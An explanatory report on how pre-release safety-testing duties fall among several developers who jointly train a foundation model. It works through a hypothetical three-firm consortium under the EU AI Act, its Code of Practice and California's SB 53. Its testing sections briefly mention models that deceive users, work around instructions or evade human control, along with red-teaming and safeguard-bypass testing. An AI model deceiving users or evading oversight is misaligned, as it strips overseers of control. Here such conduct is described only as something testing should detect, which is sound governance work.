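# Responsibility for pre-release safety testing when several developers share a foundation model

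## How developers share a model, and why testing can fall between them

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training begins with pre-training, a long run over a very large body of text, images or code, followed by post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, change it or release it.

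Pre-release safety testing means testing a model's dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and safeguards before outsiders can use it. A company that builds a model alone has no other developer to leave this testing to. When several organisations contribute training work, data or computing power to the same model, responsibility is less clear, because each of these co-developers may have a plausible argument that one of the others should do the testing.

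### Forms of sharing

Partners share a model most fully when they carry out a single training run together, with engineers from several organisations working on the same code and the same checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from points during training). Japan has a large project of roughly this kind. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) describes a company, Noetra, with 44 investors, whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Its research organisation centres on engineers seconded from the core members, a national research institute, the AI firm Preferred Networks and others. Because Noetra is a single company with one president, an outsider knows where to send a question about testing, but a joint run can also rest only on an agreement between the partners, which leaves no single organisation to ask.

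Other partners share only an input to training, such as data or computing power. They may pool data by handing over copies or by running part of the training on the data owner's machines. With the second method, the other partners never read the data and see only its effect on the weights. Partners may also pool computing power, or borrow it from a party that takes no part in the training. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that the British firm Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a model called Lumen Sovereign, with the training to run on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. A supercomputer's operator can see how much computation a job uses and can stop the job, but usually learns little about what the resulting model can do.

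Partners can also split the work by stage, with one pre-training the model and another post-training it. The Nemotron Coalition, which the chipmaker NVIDIA announced at its 2026 GTC conference, combines this with joint training. Its members include Cursor, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* (2026). Mistral and NVIDIA develop the base model together, and the other members bring "data, evaluations and domain expertise" to post-training, as DevStyler quotes the announcement. A member could contribute evaluations without running any safety tests. NVIDIA expects Cursor, for instance, to supply "real-world performance requirements and evaluation datasets".

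Another arrangement is commissioned development, in which a client sets the requirements and pays a developer to train the model. The client may receive the weights at the end. Knowledge of the model is split between the client, who knows its intended use, and the developer, who knows how it was made.

Nobody can say precisely how common these arrangements are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the industry, with 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links after filtering. Partnerships are very common in the map, but the label also covers IBM's embedding of OpenAI models in its consulting platform, which looks more like a customer relationship than joint training. Public documents also omit private deals, so the map gives no count of shared training runs. Cen and colleagues do state that responsibility for a system fragments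 when many organisations jointly produce and deploy it.

### What the testing consists of

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could give real help with something like making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Testers set tasks, score the results and compare the scores with a level they fixed beforehand, often based on how human experts or novices perform. A model may be able to do a task but refuse, or may fail only because it was prompted badly. To find the upper limit of its abilities, testers have to use tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training that removes the refusals. That training requires the model's weights or the cooperation of someone who has them.

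In red-teaming, people or other AI models act as attackers and look for harmful behaviour that a fixed list of tasks would miss, including tendencies to deceive the user or work around instructions. Safeguard testing is narrower. Testers check whether the model's refusals, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of users hold up against someone determined to get past them. The results apply only to the combination of model and filters tested. If a partner later publishes the weights, others can run the model without those filters.

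These tests happen at different stages. Testers can run capability evaluations on checkpoints during pre-training, as an early warning, and again on the finished pre-trained model. They need to repeat them after post-training, which can bring out abilities that the pre-trained model showed only faintly. Safeguard tests have to wait for the release candidate, because the safeguards aren't complete until then. Testers then need to repeat much of this work for each new version. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists continuing evaluation "as versions and application contexts change" as part of evaluation work, along with joint red-teaming under controlled conditions and protocols that cover risk classification, test conditions and how results are presented.

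Agreeing on testing protocols is difficult. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, found that organisations differ in their protocols, threat models (assumptions about who attacks and how), number of attempts allowed, methods of judging answers and reporting. The number of attempts alone can reverse a result. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker succeeds about 5% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with a thousand. Two partners could report those two figures for the same model and both describe their tests as red-teaming.

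### North, South and West

In a hypothetical project, three organisations, North, South and West, agree to build one language model. North directs the project and does the first stretch of pre-training. South continues the pre-training and adds a private dataset that the other two cannot inspect. West does the post-training. At the end, all three hold the weights. Laws rely on the usual measure of a training effort's size, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

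| Partner | Contribution | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Direction of the project; pre-training | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| South | Further pre-training; private dataset | 3×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
| West | Post-training | 2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |

European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its most capable class. No two of the three partners use that much compute together. North and South, the largest pair, use 9×10^24 FLOP. The total passes the threshold halfway through West's post-training, the smallest of the three contributions.

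To test this model properly, and to act on the results, somebody needs to know what went into it, have the weights, be good at testing and be able to stop the release. Inside one company those things may sit in different departments, but they answer to the same management. Here they are scattered. Only South knows what its dataset contains. If it includes detailed laboratory work on viruses, South has reason to expect trouble on a biology evaluation, while North and West see a model that has become somewhat better at biology and may not wonder why. (If the dataset happens to contain the test questions, the scores are inflated, and again only South can check.)

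The developers may also differ in testing skill. Suppose only West employs experienced red-teamers, but it receives the model last, so they have little time to test before the release date. North directs the project and can call off the release, but South and West have their own copies of the weights and could still release the model unless an agreement binds them to North's decision.

A test can be missed even when each partner behaves sensibly. North evaluates its own checkpoint for dangerous capabilities and finds nothing alarming. South doesn't repeat the evaluation because it reasons that it has only added data to a model North already tested. West tests only the refusals it trained. As a result, nobody has run a dangerous-capability evaluation on the finished model, which is the one the public will use. North and West may also have both run the same well-known refusal benchmark because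 it is easy to run, but with different numbers of attempts, so they cannot reconcile their scores. An independent repeat is a good check on the first result, but the partners have to plan it for that purpose.

### The problem of many hands

The general difficulty is older than AI. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to government actions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual answers, based on hierarchy and collective responsibility, distort the notion of responsibility. He defended personal responsibility based on causal and volitional criteria.

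Thompson (2017) states those criteria in a later essay in *Designing Responsibility*. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it, by act or omission, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so North has a poor excuse if it never asked what was in South's dataset. Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", because if it clears one person it clears everyone else too, and no one is responsible. Co-developers are prone to believe that someone else will do the testing, which fails as an excuse for the same reason.

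Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, restates the four levels at which she saw it operate. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers build separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may be at fault as well as software. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because many systems incorporate pre-trained components that are themselves the product of many hands. For example, West starts from South's checkpoint, and South started from North's. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through such a history as a technical challenge that people can address.

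*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the organisation, still the natural unit in much of this thinking, no longer fits. Several organisations now produce an AI system's behaviour together, each controlling its own part and typically none controlling the whole. Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as a mechanism in which an actor accounts for its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The mechanism fails if the wrong actor gives the account. They also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an actor cannot see along the chain, often only a step or two away. They warn that a whole system is hard to evaluate when its components have been evaluated under different threat models.

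Cobbe and colleagues mainly discuss AI sold as a cloud service, where a customer may not know who supplies its supplier. One of their doubts is whether joint responsibility can work between parties that may not know of each other. That doubt hardly applies to co-developers, who know one another and can negotiate. But the horizon still limits what they can see of each other's work. North, for example, cannot see South's data.

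In another respect, co-developers are worse off because their contributions do not stay separate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) compare AI with ordinary manufactured goods in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself is defective, if integrating it into the larger product makes it defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in the integration. That rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. They point out that once another party has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its parts. North supplied about 55% of the computation in the example, but all three partners' work ends up in the same weights, so a test of North's checkpoint is not a test of 55% of the final model.

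This is also why good communication would not be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, gives three reasons why the party that is supposed to manage a risk may not know about it. Commercial confidentiality may stop another party from sharing what it knows, the party that created the risk may be unaware of it, or the risk may come from the interaction of several parties' work. The study is about businesses that use autonomous AI, but the same reasons apply to developers who share a model. South's virus data might do little harm in a model that follows instructions badly, and West's post-training might be harmless on a model without virology knowledge. Only a test of the combined model would then reveal the danger, and neither partner would have anything to disclose beforehand.

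There is some evidence that engineers see safety as someone else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged harms but nearly always placed the duty to deal with them elsewhere in the supply chain. One, who assembled translation demonstrations from existing open-source components, declined full responsibility for the framework he had built on and said the final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' existing contacts, and the questions were about harms in general, not dangerous capabilities. The interviews show that some engineers hold this attitude, but not how often a test is missed because of it.

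Thompson proposes that, before anything goes wrong, an organisation name particular people to oversee its structure and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect this. Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two requirements conflict, since the most useful knowledge tends to come from inside. The same conflict arises among North, South and West. South knows the private dataset best, but also has the most to lose from a bad result on it. An outside tester has no such stake, but starts out knowing nothing about the data.

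## Who must test under European Union law

Under the European Union's AI Act, one party, the provider, is responsible for testing a foundation model before release. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model. The Act also regulates importers, distributors and deployers of finished AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on a model, but for the models themselves it regulates only the provider, as the European Commission explains in its 2026 answers to frequent questions. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. If North is the provider of the shared model, South and West have no testing duty of their own under these rules, however much they contributed.

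### Finding the provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider must develop the model or have someone else develop it, and must also place it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges. A partner that meets only one of these conditions is not the provider. South trains the shared model using 3×10^24 FLOP, but if North alone releases it, under North's name, South is not the provider because it has not placed the model on the market.

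The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to typical cases in paragraph 51. If a company uploads its model to someone else's online repository, the provider is the company, not the repository's owner. If a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, the member that manages the consortium and represents it to funders and authorities. The consortium itself might instead be the provider, which the Commission says needs a case-by-case assessment.

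North directs the project, so it is the natural candidate. The fit is imperfect because the Commission describes a model developed *for* a consortium, while North, South and West are developing one for themselves. But the wording allows the "different organisations" to be the members, and excluding them would leave out the most common kind of consortium.

The guidelines contain no test for when "usually" stops applying. The European Commission's 2026 answers come closest to one. The organisation that trains a model may not be the one in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically, so the Commission looks at who had authority over the training. Contracts are one factor. A consortium agreement naming North as provider is therefore useful evidence but may not settle the matter. If West in fact paid for the training, chose the data and decided the release date, the Commission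 would have grounds to look past the agreement.

The 2026 answers leave the consortium rule unchanged and otherwise refer readers to the July 2025 examples. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Commissioned development is simpler. When a client has a developer build a model and then places the model on the market, the client is the provider. If the developer markets the model under the developer's own name instead, the developer is the provider. When the client is the provider, the duty falls on the party that knows less about how the model was made. For example, a bank that commissions a model in the EU's most capable class and offers it to other firms must ensure that someone tests whether it can help with biological weapons, even if nobody at the bank has ever run such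 a test.

### First supply and the research exemption

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This can include offering a free download, giving access through a programming interface or chatbot, or installing a copy on a customer's machines. The European Commission also counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

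Partners who all hold the weights could trigger that last case by accident. If they plan a joint release in October, but West starts using its copy in June to process insurance claims from customers in France, the model may be on the EU market four months early, before anyone has finished the tests, and possibly with West as its provider. Passing a checkpoint from North to South for further training is less likely to count as placing the model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a handover between co-developers looks like development, though the Commission gives no example of one.

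Under paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines, who counts as the model's provider also depends on where the model is first supplied. Suppose North supplies the model to a company that builds it into an app. If that first supply happens in the EU, North is the provider of the model and the app company is responsible only for its app. If it happens outside the EU and the app company later sells the app in the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market at that point. North is still the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems. If it has, the app company becomes the model's provider.

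For a consortium, such an exclusion works only if every partner that has the weights respects it. North's licence terms would have little effect if South supplied the same model to European customers without them. Moving the project abroad doesn't avoid the Act, because it applies to providers wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

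Many consortia consist of universities funded by research grants, so they may hope for an exemption. Article 2(6) excludes from the Act only models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that stays among researchers can qualify, but a consortium that publishes the weights for anyone to use will find the exemption much harder to claim. The European Commission says that an open-source release can count as placing a model on the market, and that commercial supply can be free of charge. Open-source providers are excused from some paperwork, but not for the most capable models.

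### Counting the compute and notifying the Commission

Article 55 of the Act requires safety evaluations only from providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's name for its most capable class. The threshold for this class is 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's abilities or impact are comparable.

The threshold applies to the model and not to each partner's contribution, so the shared model exceeds it. Splitting the work by stage doesn't restart the count. The European Commission treats all development after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, provided that the provider or someone acting on its behalf does it. (An independent company that modifies a finished model falls under a separate rule, which depends on whether it used more than a third of the original compute.)

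The provider, most likely North in the example, must notify the Commission without delay. The notification is due at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the three partners settle a plan for 1.1×10^25 FLOP on 1 March, the notification is due by 15 March, before North has trained anything. If they waited until West's post-training pushed the total over the threshold, the notification would be months late.

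A partner's plans may also change. Suppose West originally meant to use only 0.5×10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.5×10^24, so nobody had to notify the Commission. In July West decides to use 2×10^24 instead. West's engineers know at once that the model will pass the threshold, but North may not find out until the next monthly meeting. The Commission hasn't said whether a partner's knowledge counts as the provider's. North would be wise to assume that it might, and to require its partners to report such changes within a day or two.

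#### What the partners must report

North's notification must include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. North needs more than each partner's main training figure because the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions.

| Partner | Must report to North | Can leave out |
|---|---|---|
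| North (own records) | Pre-training; the training of any earlier model whose weights it started from | Failed experiments that only taught the engineers something |
| South | Further pre-training; the generation of any synthetic data that is not public, including samples it discarded | The generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| West | Post-training that updates the weights; non-public synthetic data, as for South | Evaluations and red-teaming; training of separate reward models, which score the main model's answers |

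South's private dataset is the most likely source of error. If another model wrote part of it, the computation used to generate that text counts toward the total, including any samples South discarded. If the partners planned a total of 9.8×10^24 FLOP and South used another 0.3×10^24 on synthetic text without mentioning it, the true total would be 1.01×10^25. That is above the 10^25 threshold, so North would have failed to notify because of an omission it couldn't see.

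Imprecision matters less, because the Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. If each partner's figure is that accurate, the sum is too, because the errors cannot add up to more than 30% of the total. For the shared model, the margin runs from 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 FLOP, which spans the threshold, but whether North must notify depends on the estimate itself.

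Partners can produce these figures without disclosing much. For many language models, compute is approximately *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. With 100 billion parameters, South's 3×10^24 FLOP corresponds to five trillion tokens, and South can disclose that number without showing anyone the text. North can check the compute figure against the hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, South's work should have taken about 1.7 million chip-hours. If the log showed three million, South would need to explain the difference.

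#### Contesting the classification

North can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It would have a respectable case, because the systemic-risk class is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as the field progresses. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and the shared model exceeds it by only 10%. But the burden of proof is on North, which would need actual or forecast benchmark results, some of which West may hold. Good safeguards would not support the argument, because in the Commission's view they reduce a risk that the model still has. The duties continue to apply until the Commission accepts the argument. If North fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine North.

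### What the provider owes before release

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties are broad, and a voluntary code sets out the detail. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply, and those who don't sign must show it by other adequate means. According to the European Commission, most of the providers concerned have signed.

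Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment at least before it places the model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It always assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory may release the model only once it has found the risks acceptable, and it normally has to give the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning by the time of release.

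During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as after using a certain amount of compute. The handovers from North to South and from South to West are obvious points.

Some of these commitments are hard for a provider that shares its model. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the relevant training data, but North doesn't have South's data to pass on. Evaluators should also have enough time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks, so West would have to deliver the finished model at least four weeks before release. Until someone publishes or deletes the weights, the signatory is to keep a register of every device and location that stores them, including the copies at South and West.

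Signatories also commit, with some exceptions, to bringing in independent external evaluators. West has the red-teamers, but it would struggle to qualify as North's independent evaluator, because an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, and the two companies are partners in the same training project. West's staff could still do the provider's own evaluations. Signatories commit to ensuring that qualified teams carry these out, and the text doesn't clearly require North to employ those teams.

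#### The framework deadlines

The signatory first writes a framework, a document that describes how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must approve the framework by the earlier of two deadlines: four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market.

If North notifies on 15 March and plans to release on 1 October, the deadlines fall on 12 April and 17 September, and the framework is due on the earlier date. The partners would have to agree within weeks of starting on who assesses which risks, long before West has a model to work on. If they discovered only on 10 September that they would pass the threshold, and notified that day, the framework would be due on 17 September. That would leave the three organisations one week to agree, and they would probably have to postpone the release.

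### Whether Commitment 8 reaches the other partners

Commitment 8, "Systemic risk responsibility allocation", sounds the most useful to co-developers. Signatories promise to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Samwald and colleagues distinguish between overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. They want a signatory to divide these tasks among its supervisory board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors.

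"The organisation" means the signatory, and every level on the list is part of it except the external auditors, whom it hires. A "management body" in this chapter is a corporate organ appointed under national law. This definition fits a company's board but not a steering committee of delegates from three companies. If North signs, it has to name the North executive who is responsible for the model's risks. It does not have to name anyone at South or West, and naming them would not bind them.

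The obligation is North's, and South owes only what it has promised North in a contract. However, signatories also agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. One could therefore argue that North can't have allocated responsibility properly if the people who understand the private dataset have none. This is partly right, because signatories must give those responsible for risk adequate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". If South has that knowledge, North arguably breaks its own commitment by failing to obtain it.

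The chapter's recital on cooperation leaves this gap open. In it, signatories recognise the importance of working with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information. These parties all receive a model after someone else has built it. The recital doesn't list co-developers, although a more general recital mentions relevant actors along the value chain. In any case, recitals are statements of principle.

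Having all three partners sign the code would not help much either. South and West probably could sign, because the code is open to potential future providers. But each partner would then allocate responsibility within its own organisation, and all three might still leave the biology evaluation unassigned.

### Consortia that fit the rule badly

Some consortia have no legal personality, meaning the law doesn't recognise them as entities that can own property or be sued. Article 3(3) may cover them, since it includes any "other body". But it is hard to see how the Commission would collect a fine from a group without a bank account, or who could sign the code for it. The coordinator is a more workable choice as provider, which may be why the Commission regards it as the usual one. Partners can avoid the problem by founding a joint company, as the investors in Japan's Noetra did.

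The choice of coordinator also affects the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore matters only above a turnover of €500 million. If West has a turnover of €20 billion, it risks up to €600 million as provider, while a small non-profit coordinator risks up to €15 million. Partners might be tempted to put their smallest member forward, but the Commission could resist that by asking who was really in charge.

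When two developers jointly develop a model and release it under both their names, both could be providers under the wording of Article 3(3), and each would then owe the full assessment. One could also argue that only the developer that made the first supply placed the model on the market, because a first supply can happen only once. The guidelines contain no example of joint branding and no rule for dividing the duties between two providers. Until the Commission or a court decides such a case, it is safest for each developer to assume that it is fully responsible. They can share one set of tests, but neither should rely on the other to have done them.

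The hardest case may be a coordinator with neither the weights nor any testing staff, such as a university office that administers the grant, organises the meetings and files the reports. Under the usual rule, the office is the provider and must evaluate a model that it can't run. There is a decent argument that the rule shouldn't apply, as the office isn't technically in charge of anything. In a footnote on modified models, the European Commission mentions control over the weights as a possibly important factor in deciding who made a modification. The same reasoning would favour treating the partner that trained the model as the provider. But it concerns another question, so the office would be taking a risk if it relied on the footnote to deny being the provider.

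If the office is the provider, it needs a contract that gives it access to the weights, help from the partners' engineers and the power to stop the release. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations and may submit a less detailed report, but they still have to do the assessment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by that date into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later,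 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement against model providers went ahead.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a change from the cooperative supervision of the first year in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office now expected providers to have checked whether their models fall into the systemic-risk class and to have prepared their documents. Providers with such models received additional questions about Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The Commission did not disclose their names, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*,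 so outsiders can't tell whether any consortium was among them or, if one was, whom the AI Office contacted.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response. It also reports that civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU in an open letter to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has said it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. Its capacity is also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff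 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

The signatories of the open letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. With a shared model, the declaration is partly second-hand, since North can only add up what South and West have told it. However, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which an engineer at South who knows that the synthetic data was left out of North's total could use to report it directly.

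## Who must test under United States law and elsewhere

No federal statute in the United States requires anyone to test a foundation model before release. The nearest equivalents are two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a federal scheme under which developers can give the government early access to a model. The EU identifies one provider and counts all the computing power that went into the model. The state laws instead apply to a person who trained the model using a certain amount of computing power, so when several organisations share the training, the laws may not apply to any of them.

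### California's definition of a frontier developer

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, places its duties on a "frontier developer". The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The person must also have used, or intend to use, at least that much computing power to train it.

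The model in the running example is far too small for this law to cover, so suppose every figure is ten times larger. North then uses 6×10^25 FLOP, South 3×10^25 and West 2×10^25, for a total of 1.1×10^26. The resulting model is a frontier model because the count includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.

Under a literal reading of SB 53, though, the model has no frontier developer. North initiated the training and all three partners took part in it, but none of them has used more than 10^26 operations or intends to. That threshold applies to North even though it initiated the training. On this reading, nobody owes the public or the state anything under the law.

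The number of partners limits the gap. Three partners who split the work evenly could train a model with up to 3×10^26 operations without any of them passing the 10^26 threshold, and ten could reach 10^27. Above those totals, at least one partner must have passed the threshold. An uneven split can close the gap at a lower total. If North had used 1.05×10^26 operations on pre-training, it would be a frontier developer whatever the others added.

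North is arguably one anyway. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company uses computing power without owning the machines. By the same logic, North uses South's and West's computing power if they train to North's specification, for North's model. North would then have initiated the training and intended to use 1.1×10^26 operations. This argument is strongest for commissioned development, where the client pays for the whole run. It is weaker when South spends its own money, keeps its dataset private and leaves with its own copy of the weights. In the example, North directs the project but doesn't pay for the others' chips, so a court could rule either way.

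SB 53 could even be read to make West a frontier developer, though that reading is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the person has used the computing power, or with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. In defining a frontier model, the law adds the computing power of the original training run to that of whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". West applies 2×10^25 operations to a model already trained with 9×10^25, so the sum reaches the threshold. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model would also be a frontier developer.

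### Whether three companies can be one person

If "person" can mean North, South and West together, the difficulty is resolved, because they have used 1.1×10^26 operations between them. SB 53 doesn't define the word. Nor do the opening provisions of the Business and Professions Code, which contains the Act, at least in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009). They define "county", "oath" and "board", but not "person". Section 16 provides that the singular includes the plural, so "a person who has trained" a model can also mean persons who have trained one. This gives the group reading only limited support, because a law can apply to several persons without adding up their computing power. Section 8 also makes these provisions give way when the context requires it.

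The legislature defined "person" separately for different subjects elsewhere in the same code. For unfair competition, the word includes "associations and other organizations of persons", according to Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*. For pest control, Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 8504* (2011) lists individuals, firms and companies "or any combination thereof". That wording would settle the matter if it applied to AI. The Corporations Code is also inconsistent. *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017) contrasts its general definition, which mentions only corporations and natural persons, with a much longer list for nonprofits.

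The best evidence against the group reading comes from SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), that bill's definition of "person" included joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". A lawyer for South could argue that the legislature knew how to cover groups and chose not to in SB 53. However, SB 53 dropped the entire definition, including the part about companies, and nobody thinks it therefore exempts companies. Under its final provisions, courts must also construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

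The group reading is therefore defensible, but partners can't be sure whether a court would accept it. The legislature could settle the question. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier developer", and it could propose the wording from SB 1047. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. Adding up the partners' computing power would make this harder to tell, because South would need to know West's plans as well as its own.

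Partners who want certainty can form a joint company to do the training. The company is plainly one legal person, and it will have used all 1.1×10^26 operations.

### The revenue test

Most of SB 53's risk requirements apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer whose annual gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Partners in a training project do not become affiliates merely by signing an agreement.

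Suppose North had revenue of $200 million last year, South $3 billion and West $20 billion. If only North is the frontier developer, it is a small one, even though its partners' revenue totaled $23 billion. If North had a parent company with revenue of $400 million, their combined revenue would be $600 million and North would be a large frontier developer.

A joint company can fall below the revenue threshold for the same reason. If three partners own a third each and none of them controls it, their revenues don't count toward its total, and a new company may have had no revenue of its own in the previous year. So although a joint company is the structure that most clearly creates a frontier developer, it may not count as a large one. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

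### What California requires a developer to publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but these items do not cover testing.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer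 must also publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy.

California's SB 53 does not require the model to pass any test. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law, explains that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring safety protocols before training began and yearly audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

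A duty to test can still arise indirectly, because a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. If North is large and commits in its framework to a virology evaluation of every finished model, North breaks the law when the partners skip it. If the framework covers only "training stages conducted by North", nobody has promised to test the final model. Co-developers therefore have good reason to read one another's frameworks closely.

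North must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect North if South had given a false answer to a direct question about its dataset. North's statement would be harder to call reasonable if North had never asked.

### When a handover counts as deployment

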